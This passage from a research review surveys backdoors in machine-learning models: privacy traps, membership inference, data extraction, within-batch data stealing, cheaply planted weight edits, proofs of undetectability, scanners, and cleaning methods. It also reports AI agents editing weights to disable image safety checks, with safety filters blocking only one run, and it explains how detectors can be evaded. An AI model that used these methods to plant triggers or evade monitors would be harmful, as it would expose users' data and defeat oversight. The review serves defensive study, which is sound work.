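Refusing is normally the safe way for a model to fail, but not when its job is to check something. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a system that asks Claude to assess documents. A document with the string in a footer or comment could end the assessment before any checks run, and the record might look like a normal completion. Olejnik advises operators to filter out the string beforehand and to treat any such stop as an incomplete assessment. Frichette points out that a customer of a shared service could likewise use the string to stop an automated compliance check on their own sessions.

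Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* no longer lists it. The page now advises developers to retry refused requests on another Claude model, and warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so software that counts only errors will miss them.

The string was a public test feature, and nobody has shown that it was a backdoor in Claude's weights. The documentation attributes these refusals to the classifiers, so the check may well have been outside the model. That limits the comparison with planted triggers. Anthropic controls the servers that run Claude and could switch the feature off for everyone, but the owner of a downloadable model can't remove a trigger from copies that other people hold. Developers also knew the exact string and could filter it out. The operators of a model with a secret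 trigger don't know what to look for, so after a leak the attackers may know more than the operators do.

### A precedent from cryptography

An intruder who can replace a lock may not need to learn its secret key. In 2008 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, added a random-number generator called Dual EC to devices that encrypt companies' internet traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed Dual EC, and cryptographers had shown in 2007 that one of its public constants could have a matching secret number. Anyone who knew that number could predict the generator's output and so decrypt traffic. Press reports in 2013 strongly implied that the NSA had built in the weakness on purpose. Juniper used its own constant, and it is unclear whether anybody knew the matching number. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) found that intruders replaced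 this constant in 2012 with another, presumably one whose secret they knew, and that Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. As Checkoway and colleagues point out, hijacking the existing mechanism took only a tiny change that no test of the output could reveal, while adding a new one would have been much more conspicuous. The signature checker that Ngo and colleagues attach to a network has a similar weakness, since an intruder who swapped its public key would hold the matching secret key. The comparison fits triggers trained into the weights less well, because they have no single constant to swap. Somebody who can rewrite the weights also doesn't need the owner's backdoor, because planting a new one by direct editing takes little effort. The Juniper case therefore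 gives good reason to guard the files of a model with a built-in lock, but it is only weak evidence that an ownership mark makes a model easier for intruders to take over.

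## What can attackers do with the same techniques?

Hintersdorf and colleagues planted backdoors that stopped a model from connecting people's names with their faces. An attacker can instead plant a backdoor that makes a model collect private data. The usual victim is a company that downloads a free model and fine-tunes it on its own records, such as medical notes or customers' emails. Because the model learns from these records, the company may expose them when it lets outsiders use the model, even though the records themselves never leave its computers.

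### Models that store their training examples

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, describe "data traps", which are neurons that each store one training example. A simple neuron multiplies its input x by a set of weights w and adds a number b. It passes on the result if that is positive and otherwise stays inactive. When the network trains on an example that activates the neuron, w changes by some multiple of x, and b changes by the same multiple of 1. Anyone who knows the old values and can read the new ones, w′ and b′, can therefore recover the example:

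$$
x=\frac{w'-w}{b'-b}.
$$

In an ordinary network this fails, because many examples activate the same neuron and their changes blur together. Feng and Tramèr set the weights so that few examples activate each trap, and the first to do so switches it off for the rest of training. The trap stays on if the network classifies that example correctly, which happens about one time in ten with ten classes. Unlike most backdoors, this one activates during training, and the victim's own data triggers it.

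Researchers planted 64 traps in a small image network, and most of the pictures they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals. They also recovered examples from two larger models, an image classifier and the language model BERT, including whole questions such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?" But the traps lowered the larger models' accuracy by taking up space needed for ordinary work, and traps that failed to switch off could ruin a model. The experiments covered only classification tasks in which the victim fine-tunes all the weights. Reading the traps in the larger models requires access to the finished weights, although fewer than 10,000 queries were enough for a simple network.

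Companies that train on sensitive data sometimes use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. The formal guarantee is

$$
\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .
$$

A is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, S is any set of possible results, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. The privacy budget is ε (epsilon), and a smaller budget means less leakage. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data can become at most 73% sure if ε is 1, but up to 99.97% sure if ε is 8.

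A budget of 8 therefore guarantees very little. Some developers accept budgets that large because they expect the real leakage to be much smaller. The standard training method, DP-SGD, limits each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise. Its guarantee covers a worst case in which one weight gets a large update only if a particular record is present. Developers don't expect this in an ordinary model, but Feng and Tramèr built a model in which it happens at every training step. In their tests on image networks with some weights frozen, an attacker who could only query the finished model learned nearly as much as the guarantee allows. The guarantee still holds, and a small budget still protects the records. But a company that starts from an untrusted model can't assume the leakage will stay far below the limit.

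### Finding out whose records a model has seen

Sometimes an attacker only wants to find out whether a certain record was in the training data. Researchers call this attack membership inference. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on the notes of patients with one disease, knowing that a person's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis.

In a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) make this attack stronger by tampering with the model first. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker could write to the victim's data. Here the attacker needs only a list of records to look for. The attacker trains a language model to memorise the whole list, then publishes it. When the victim fine-tunes the model, its memory of a listed record strengthens if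 that record is in the victim's data and fades if it is not. The attacker later checks how well the model predicts each record to infer which ones the data included.

The table shows how many records in the victim's data the attacker identified, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of records outside that data.

| Model and records | Untampered model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet pictures | 18.8% | 50.3% |
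| GPT-Neo, personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo, personal details, fine-tuned with LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo, personal details, fine-tuned with 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patient records | 2.4% | 93.3% |

For CLIP, the attacker instead made the model unusually bad at the listed pictures, so that it improved only on those in the victim's data. The attack on GPT-Neo still worked well after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the tampering didn't make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. However, each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which made it easier to memorise. QLoRA, a form of LoRA that uses less precise numbers to save memory, removed most of the attacker's advantage.

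Wen and colleagues suggest that the attacker's list might contain proprietary data, and that the attacker might want to know whether somebody trained on it. Dataset owners mark their data to find out the same thing, so whether this counts as an attack depends on who is doing the checking.

### Getting a model to repeat its training data

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can recover training data they have never seen. Before releasing a language model, the attacker trains it to answer a particular instruction by repeating a question from its training data. After a company fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers, the same instruction makes the model repeat the company's questions. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew the questions' opening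 words. The attacker could only send messages to the fine-tuned model and read its replies.

The attack works because several popular fine-tuning tools train the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should therefore make the questions much harder to recover. Zhang and colleagues tried longer fine-tuning and differential privacy, but neither stopped the attack without making the model considerably worse.

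Passwords and access keys are harder to steal this way because they look random and appear rarely. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) target them in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* by tampering with the code that comes with a model rather than with the model's weights. During fine-tuning, the code looks for such secrets and trains the model to reveal them in reply to the attacker's queries. In the main tests, the attack recovered over 98% of the secrets exactly, and it would work even if the training computer had no internet connection. Nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied with the model.

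Researchers have also extended these attacks to capture or leak data. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a tampered add-on module that stores training examples when several organisations fine-tune a language model together. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) examines private information that a model handles while in use. The four models it reports on protected this information on ordinary inputs but leaked more of it when a trigger word was present.

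### Stealing from other users

Online services usually process several people's requests in a batch to make better use of their hardware. The requests shouldn't affect one another. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, shows how a backdoor can break this separation. The backdoor is in the model's architecture, the sequence of operations it performs, and doesn't change its weights. A few added operations check one request for a trigger and, if it is present, copy data from one request to another.

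An attacker who sends the trigger can receive another user's answer or control the answer that user gets. Both attacks work every time because the model is just copying memory. To learn the other user's question, the attacker must get the model to repeat it, which succeeded 93 to 100% of the time with the best settings for each of three language models. The attacker can't choose whose requests share the batch, so the method is better suited to collecting data from whichever users happen to be in it than to spying on a particular person.

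Küchler and colleagues also propose a check that can prove a model free of such leaks. The property to prove is non-interference, which means that each user's output depends only on that user's input. The checker numbers the users and follows every value through the model's calculation, recording the lowest and highest user number that could have affected it. When the model combines two values, the rule is

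$$
(a,b)\star(c,d)=\big(\min(a,c),\,\max(b,d)\big).
$$

Two values that depend only on user 3 are both labelled (3, 3), and so is their combination. Combining one of them with a value from user 5 gives a result labelled (3, 5), and the two different numbers show that data may have mixed. No later combination can make the numbers equal again, so later steps can't hide a leak from the checker.

In a test on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, the checker proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. These leaks were accidental and probably hard to exploit. They came from a compression step that uses the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so one user's input can slightly change another's result. The checker could not classify the other 1,050 files either way. It handles only models whose data sizes are fixed in advance, and it needs a rule for every operation they use.

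Each proof also covers only the input sizes checked, so a company has to check every version it runs. The guarantee covers only leaks between users, so a model that passes can still have an ordinary backdoor in its weights.

### Planting has become cheap

The $1.74 AI editing sessions described earlier changed small language models. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (*TrojanMaxxing*, 2026) tried the same approach on five models that handle both images and text, with up to 4.3 billion parameters. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 edit the weights directly instead of training the models. The agents worked offline and couldn't look up earlier research. Each successful run cost between $9 and $30 and changed less than 0.03% of the weights.

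Three of the models screen images for harmful content. Adding the trigger, a change to the image too faint for people to see, made the edited models pass 93 to 100% of the images they would otherwise have blocked. This trigger disables a safety check, whereas BackdoorAlign uses one to make a model refuse harmful requests. The other two models read text in images, and the trigger made them return the attacker's text 78 to 100% of the time. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

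Anthropic's safety filters blocked only one run, perhaps because the instructions presented the job as harmless weight editing. However, an AI auditor that later inspected the weights flagged every edited model.

Backdoors can do more damage in coding agents, which run commands on a user's computer. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine.

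Other work shows that such an attack takes little effort. In *Lazare, veni foras*, also from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited seven neurons in an agent with 8 billion parameters. The agent then issued the planted command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. They describe a 27-billion-parameter model as "equally vulnerable", but its activation rate was only 51% when they prepared the edit with the same small number of examples, and 84% with about a hundred times as many. The security company AISLE, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, reports that one person with one graphics processor made backdoored coding models, each taking from 14 minutes to a few hours. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, these models included malicious code every time.

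### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers built all of these backdoors as demonstrations. The real attacks on AI developers that security researchers reported in autumn 2026 used ordinary malware. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft software package for building agents contained a program that stole login credentials. *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a fake code editor add-on that gave attackers lasting remote access, a "backdoor" in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer.

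Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware hidden in a model file can run as soon as somebody loads the file, and that ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence against it. A backdoor in the weights is learned behaviour, so it contains no such code for a scanner to find.

None of these works reports criminals using a trigger planted in a model's weights. One likely reason is that malware gets attackers something useful sooner, such as a stolen password, whereas a backdoored model is useless to them until somebody downloads it and gives it valuable data or access. But a successful backdoor would leave little evidence, so some cases may have gone undetected.

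### Does protective research help attackers?

Most of what protective researchers want from a backdoor had a hostile use first.

| What the planter wants | Protective use | Hostile use | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response that only the key holder can activate | Proving who owns a model | Making a stop sign look like a speed limit | Hostile |
| A trigger that still works after later training | Trigger-based ownership marks that outlast fine-tuning | Backdoors that outlast the victim's retraining | Hostile |
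| A trigger that is hard to notice | Test questions that look ordinary | Invisible changes to an image | Hostile |
| Evidence of what a model trained on | Marks in datasets | Membership inference | Hostile |
| Recognising a copy by its replies | Finding stolen models | Finding companies that use a tampered model | Protective |

This order supports the view that protective research gives attackers little. Attack researchers have also made their own progress on persistence. A year before Adi and colleagues proposed their ownership marks, the backdoor in *BadNets* partly survived retraining, and *Sleeper Agents* later showed that backdoors could survive safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) went further by poisoning 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch. After a clean training process turned the models into agents, the largest, with 4 billion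 parameters, still ran the planted command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present.

The agents in the *TrojanMaxxing* experiments also designed invisible triggers without any papers to consult. However, the models behind the agents may have learned from published papers, including protective ones, during training, which weakens the evidence that they came up with the triggers independently. Zeng and colleagues likewise report that an AI agent discovered their central idea by itself. If such agents can already work out the methods, withholding papers on protective backdoors would make little difference.

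Researchers who plant backdoors for protection publish solutions to problems that attackers also need to solve. Russinovich and colleagues found a way to keep a trigger working under unfamiliar system prompts, which would help an attacker who doesn't know how a company will set up the model. Nasery and colleagues planted thousands of triggers in one model without significantly reducing its abilities. Bouaziz and colleagues planted a secret that never appears in the training data, so searching the data for it would find nothing, although a routine quality filter caught the texts they used to plant it.

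The last row of the table shows the clearest overlap. Companies don't always say which model they started from, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues planted a second backdoor that lets the attacker recognise models derived from the tampered one. This backdoor serves the same purpose as an ownership mark, but a simple trigger is probably enough for it, so the attacker gains little from the more advanced marking schemes.

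Research on protective backdoors probably does little to help attackers hide theirs, since they already have triggers that people can't see. It could help them more in making backdoors that are hard to remove. An ownership mark has to survive a thief who is trying to remove it, while an attacker's backdoor often only has to survive fine-tuning by someone who doesn't suspect it is there. A marking method that met the owner's goal would therefore make backdoors more persistent than attackers usually need.

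Owners don't have such a method yet, as Nasery and co-authors' attacks on ten marking schemes showed. But several of those schemes failed because the thief blocked or altered the model's replies, which left the backdoor in the weights. An unsuspecting user wouldn't do that, so the same methods might be more useful to an attacker than these failures suggest.

None of these studies measured how much attackers gain from protective research. Researchers could test this by repeating the offline experiments with two groups of AI agents, giving both groups papers on attacks but only one group papers on ownership marks. They could then compare how long each group's backdoors survive fine-tuning.

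## Can anyone check a model for planted triggers?

A company that downloads a model usually can't tell who has changed its weights, and it can't test every possible trigger because there are far too many. Better inspection tools help in many cases, but for some kinds of network, computer scientists have proved that no inspection can reliably find a backdoor.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

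*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but these almost never contain the trigger.

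If the bank can only query the model, the firm can make the backdoor respond only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, an idea that Ngo and colleagues later used to show ownership. Without the secret key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A bank that has the model's files might still notice the signature checker. But Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It works in simple networks whose first step uses a set of random numbers. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly and rigs only those numbers. Telling rigged numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

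Those networks had only one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers that training never changes. This turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.
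- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the pixels of a digital image.

The planter secretly chooses a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and then draws the random table A in such a way that Az is almost zero. If g stands for the later layers and F for the whole network, then for any input x

$$
F(x+z)=g(Ax+Az)\approx g(Ax)=F(x).
$$

Adding z changes every number in the input but hardly changes the output. Most triggers produce an answer the planter chose, but z instead lets the key holder create different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. This could cause false matches in a system that compares images.

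An inspector with every weight still can't reliably tell whether anyone planted a backdoor. If honest and backdoored models are equally common, guessing gives her a 50% chance of being right. Even with unlimited computing power, her chance is at most

$$
\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{2},\qquad \varepsilon \approx C\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}\,\log\frac{n}{m}} ,
$$

where C is a constant that the proof doesn't specify. If C were 1 and the first layer turned a million numbers into 100, she would be right at most about 52% of the time. The reason is that an honest table almost certainly has lists like z as well, although nobody knows them. The planter hasn't added a weakness that the honest network lacks, but does know where one is. The inspector can't work out z from the weights either, unless she can solve mathematical problems that underlie much of modern cryptography.

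The proof doesn't cover today's language models, which don't have a fixed random first layer of this kind. The practical demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues was also small, using a network for pictures of clothing. Its first layer turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers. With C equal to 1, the formula would allow an inspector to be right about 80% of the time, so the theorem guarantees little for a network of that shape.

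They also tested how hard it is to find z, using first layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted list gave an output of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best results from three search methods were 0.03 to 0.13. But in these tests they planted the backdoor so strongly that the statistical guarantee no longer applied. They think efficient programs would still fail to detect it, but haven't proved this.

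### The same backdoor as a public proof of origin

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that z can also show who trained a model. Anyone can check a claim by sending the model an input of all zeros and then z, and seeing whether the two outputs are nearly the same. The proof shows that nobody but the trainer can produce a list that passes, even with all the weights, unless they can break the underlying cryptography. Earlier ownership marks were open to false claims because a claimant could choose triggers that many models would answer in the same way.

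Publishing z also gives everyone the backdoor, and other people could present the same list as their own. A zero-knowledge proof, which Adi and colleagues suggested for their marks, would let the trainer prove they know z without revealing it. Bogdanov and colleagues expect this to be practical because the check is simple. Their theorem covers forgery but not removal. A thief could probably spoil the match by adding a little random noise to the first layer, because the match depends on a very precise cancellation.

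### Protection without detection

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to do this. The customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the firm followed the agreed training procedure, including how it chose the random numbers. This suits a firm that supplies only computing power, but not one that also designs the training. Fine-tuning the finished model may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the customer knows how large a change the trigger makes, but whoever plants the backdoor can design a trigger that withstands the noise if they expect it.

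Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that users can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it. Their techniques build on the idea of working out the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs. The simplest example is a rule f for which f(x + y) always equals f(x) + f(y). Instead of submitting x, the user picks a random r and computes

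$$
f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).
$$

Each of the two inputs looks random on its own, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. The method depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, and loan decisions and conversations don't obviously have one.

### Limits on hiding a poisoned backdoor

These undetectable backdoors require the planter to rig the random numbers or change the model directly. Somebody who can only poison the training data has less room to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the rule for recognising triggers enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can learn that rule too. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, Train the training procedure, and B a check for whether a model gives the planted response. Then

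$$
h(x)=B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x\big)
$$

is itself a program that recognises triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally good program. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker's model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. When the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy. Defenders given the same number of examples reached 85 to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the models and the defenders scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

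The hard part for the defender is getting examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried an existing search tool on backdoors that can require several words or phrases at once. When the backdoor required one or two, the tool's examples were as useful as perfect ones, but when it required ten, most attempts failed. The result also matters to owners who reveal their marks in disputes, because if all the triggers follow one rule, as in DNF, thieves who have seen enough of them could learn the rule.

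This proof doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Planting simple backdoors by direct editing has become easy, but that doesn't mean AI agents can already produce cryptographic ones.

### How well current detectors work

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that needs the model's weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to repeat the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation and searches the output for possible triggers. It then tests whether each candidate draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the answer unusually predictable. An inspector often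 doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be about 20%. Even a much lower rate would matter to a site that hosts many models. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that found 88% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones.

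The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It worked less well on backdoors that insert insecure code, because the code varies. Some triggers also leave little text for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

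Other researchers look for the trigger without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights of a fine-tuned model. In two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when an attacker designed the training to avoid the parts of the network that the method scans, it found none of the 16 triggers, and the backdoors were no less effective.

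An operator can also watch for a backdoor activating while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests on models with planted backdoors in which simple classifiers used the models' internal activity to detect almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, even when the classifiers' training examples didn't include the trigger. Such a monitor could stop a harmful action even if nobody knew what had triggered it. But these were controlled experiments, and an attacker might train a model to evade this kind of monitor too.

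### Planting backdoors to test the detectors

Researchers need to know which models contain backdoors before they can tell what a detector missed, so they plant the backdoors themselves. They typically plant a known trigger in one copy of a clean model, leave another copy unchanged, and count how often the detector is right about each.

Planted behaviour can be harmless. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used triggers that make a model continue an English text in French or German. Some patterns of internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but didn't necessarily control the switch of language. Suppressing different patterns could stop the switch. A defender who finds the part of a network that recognises a trigger may therefore still not know which part to change.

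*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes test backdoors that make an AI agent signal when it recognises the trigger. In one, the trigger is a user located in Reykjavik, and the agent writes "Magic location detected!" before carrying out a harmful task. Researchers can therefore measure recognition and harmful action separately. If a cleaning method stops the action but the agent still writes the phrase, part of the backdoor remains.

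Such tests show how well a detector finds the kinds of backdoor its testers thought of. The fall from 14 out of 14 to 0 out of 16 shows how much the result can depend on whether the attacker knows the detector. The clean models are also often too simple. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that earlier detectors of this kind used clean models trained on ordinary tasks. As far as its authors know, none of those models had a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor, or a backdoor-like change that its user had asked for.

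Protective triggers are changes of this kind. A password lock could set off a false alarm that the published error rates don't predict. A detector can also miss protective triggers, and Microsoft warns that its own scanner may miss ownership marks. A clean result therefore doesn't show that a model has no marks, and an attacker might be able to hide a malicious backdoor by planting it the way owners plant their marks.

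### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

*Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but newer methods target the backdoor directly. Antipov's Russian-language article *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (2026) describes three. One finds and removes the backdoor's influence in the small sets of weights that methods like LoRA add. This cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another steers malicious behaviour into a separate block during training, so that developers can switch the block off before release. In most tests on four model families, 0 to 10% of attacks still worked.

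The third method uses planted backdoors as probes. Researchers make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different known trigger in each one. If the same internal components change in every copy, they probably help turn triggers into actions. The researchers suppress those components in the suspect model and then fine-tune it briefly to restore its normal performance.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on harmless extra material and then make it unlearn that material, which also removes most of the backdoor. They compared this method with seven earlier ones on three language models that carried both malicious backdoors and an owner's mark.

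| Cleaning method | Malicious triggers that still worked | Owner's mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | Present |
| Fine-Mixing, Model-Merging, Information Conflicts, SANDE and W2SDefense | 20–60% | Destroyed |
| BEEAR | 30–33% | Kept |
| Locphylax | 13–27% | Kept |
| BackFlush with standard unlearning | 1–2% | Destroyed |
| BackFlush with gentler unlearning | Under 1% | Kept |

The gentler version also damaged the models least. It raised their perplexity on a set of short stories from 5.5–5.8 to 6.1–7.3, while every other method raised it to 8–16. The results are promising, but they include only whether the owner's mark passed its test, not how close it came to failing.

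### When cleaning destroys an owner's mark

Six of the nine cleaning methods in the table destroyed the mark along with some or most of the malicious backdoors. Asokan's *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy* explains that two protections can conflict if one depends on a weakness that the other is meant to fix, or if the later one overwrites what the earlier one changed. An ownership mark based on a backdoor conflicts with cleaning for both reasons.

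Asokan and Szyller tested other combinations, pairing three ways of showing ownership with differential privacy and with training against adversarial examples. They counted a combination as a conflict if it too greatly reduced the model's accuracy or the effectiveness of either protection. A later tool from Asokan's group, DEF\CON, predicts conflicts from how each protection works. It was 90% accurate on combinations that earlier work had tested and 81% accurate on 30 new ones. An owner could use such predictions to check for conflicts before adding a mark.

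BackFlush seems to avoid the conflict, though probably not permanently. Rachapudi and colleagues note that an owner's mark and a malicious backdoor work in the same way. A tool that isn't given either trigger can therefore spare the mark only if the two are stored or planted differently. An attacker who copied the owner's planting method might then get the same protection. The experiments used malicious triggers planted by ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether BackFlush would remove a backdoor designed to look like a mark.

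The conflict also weakens the mark as evidence. A customer can have a good security reason to run the same cleaning tool a thief would use, so a missing mark doesn't show that anyone tried to hide a theft. The owner can offer to test the cleaned model and plant the mark again for a licensed customer. If the owner makes the mark resistant to every cleaning tool, the customer may no longer be able to remove a malicious backdoor made with the same method.

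### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A buyer may also fear that a model's maker has kept hidden control over it. That fear played a part in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts let the military use Claude except for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the company refused a demand to allow all lawful uses. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

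The government argued that Anthropic could alter or disable its model because of the company's views on AI safety. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company replied in a court filing that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic couldn't see how it was used and had no technical means or "kill switch" to control it. Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

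Nobody showed that Claude contained a planted backdoor. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Karen Henderson said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the government's concern would remain even without a kill switch, because the model was unpredictable and the Pentagon would soon need a newer version. Testing could have revealed some backdoors, but it couldn't have proved there were none or determined what Anthropic might put into a future model.

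On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found ample support for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. A federal court in California had sided with Anthropic in a parallel case about a designation under a different law. Axios reports that a judge there granted the company's request for a pause before the Washington court heard arguments in May. In August the California court ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according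 to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The September ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

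## What rules should govern deliberate backdoors in research and products?

Because testing can't rule out hidden triggers, a buyer has to rely partly on what a model's maker discloses. There is no common rule for what makers should disclose, and researchers, who planted nearly all the backdoors described so far, don't agree on what it should be.

### What researchers publish and what they hold back

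The table compares six works discussed earlier.

| Work | Purpose | What it says about misuse | What it makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *Backdoor4Good* | Protective | No ethics section | Code, data and the triggers |
| Hintersdorf and colleagues | Protective | No ethics section in the main text | Code |
| Cheng and colleagues | Protective | Limitations section, but nothing on misuse there | The trigger phrases and the prompt that generated them |
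| Bouaziz and colleagues | Protective | Warns that the method could plant harmful behaviour | A sample secret and a sample poisoned text |
| Feng and Tramèr | Attack | Warns that developers trust shared models, but has no ethics section in the main text | Code for all experiments |
| *LLM Forensics* | Analysis | Warns that its methods could help attackers | Analysis tools, under a licence that forbids using them to build models with harmful hidden behaviour |

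Only one of the four protective works discusses how someone could misuse its method. Hintersdorf and colleagues do call backdoors "dual-use", but they mean that a known attack also has a good use. Six papers are too few to show what the whole field does, but people who set out to protect something may not think of their own method as an attack.

Recent papers on attacks often give more detail about ethics and what they release. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists everyone the work might affect and applies the principles of the Menlo Report, an ethics guide for computer research. It withholds the altered models, the poisoned data and any automated attack tools. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also withholds models and data, but refers readers to public methods for recreating them. *Lethe* (2025), which covers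 removing backdoors from models, withholds the weights and the exact triggers but supplies scripts that generate backdoored models.

An attacker can run published poisoning scripts to make a backdoored model, so withholding the weights does little to stop attacks. It does more to prevent accidents, because someone looking for a free model could download a backdoored one without noticing. Publishing the scripts doesn't carry this risk, since people only run them deliberately.

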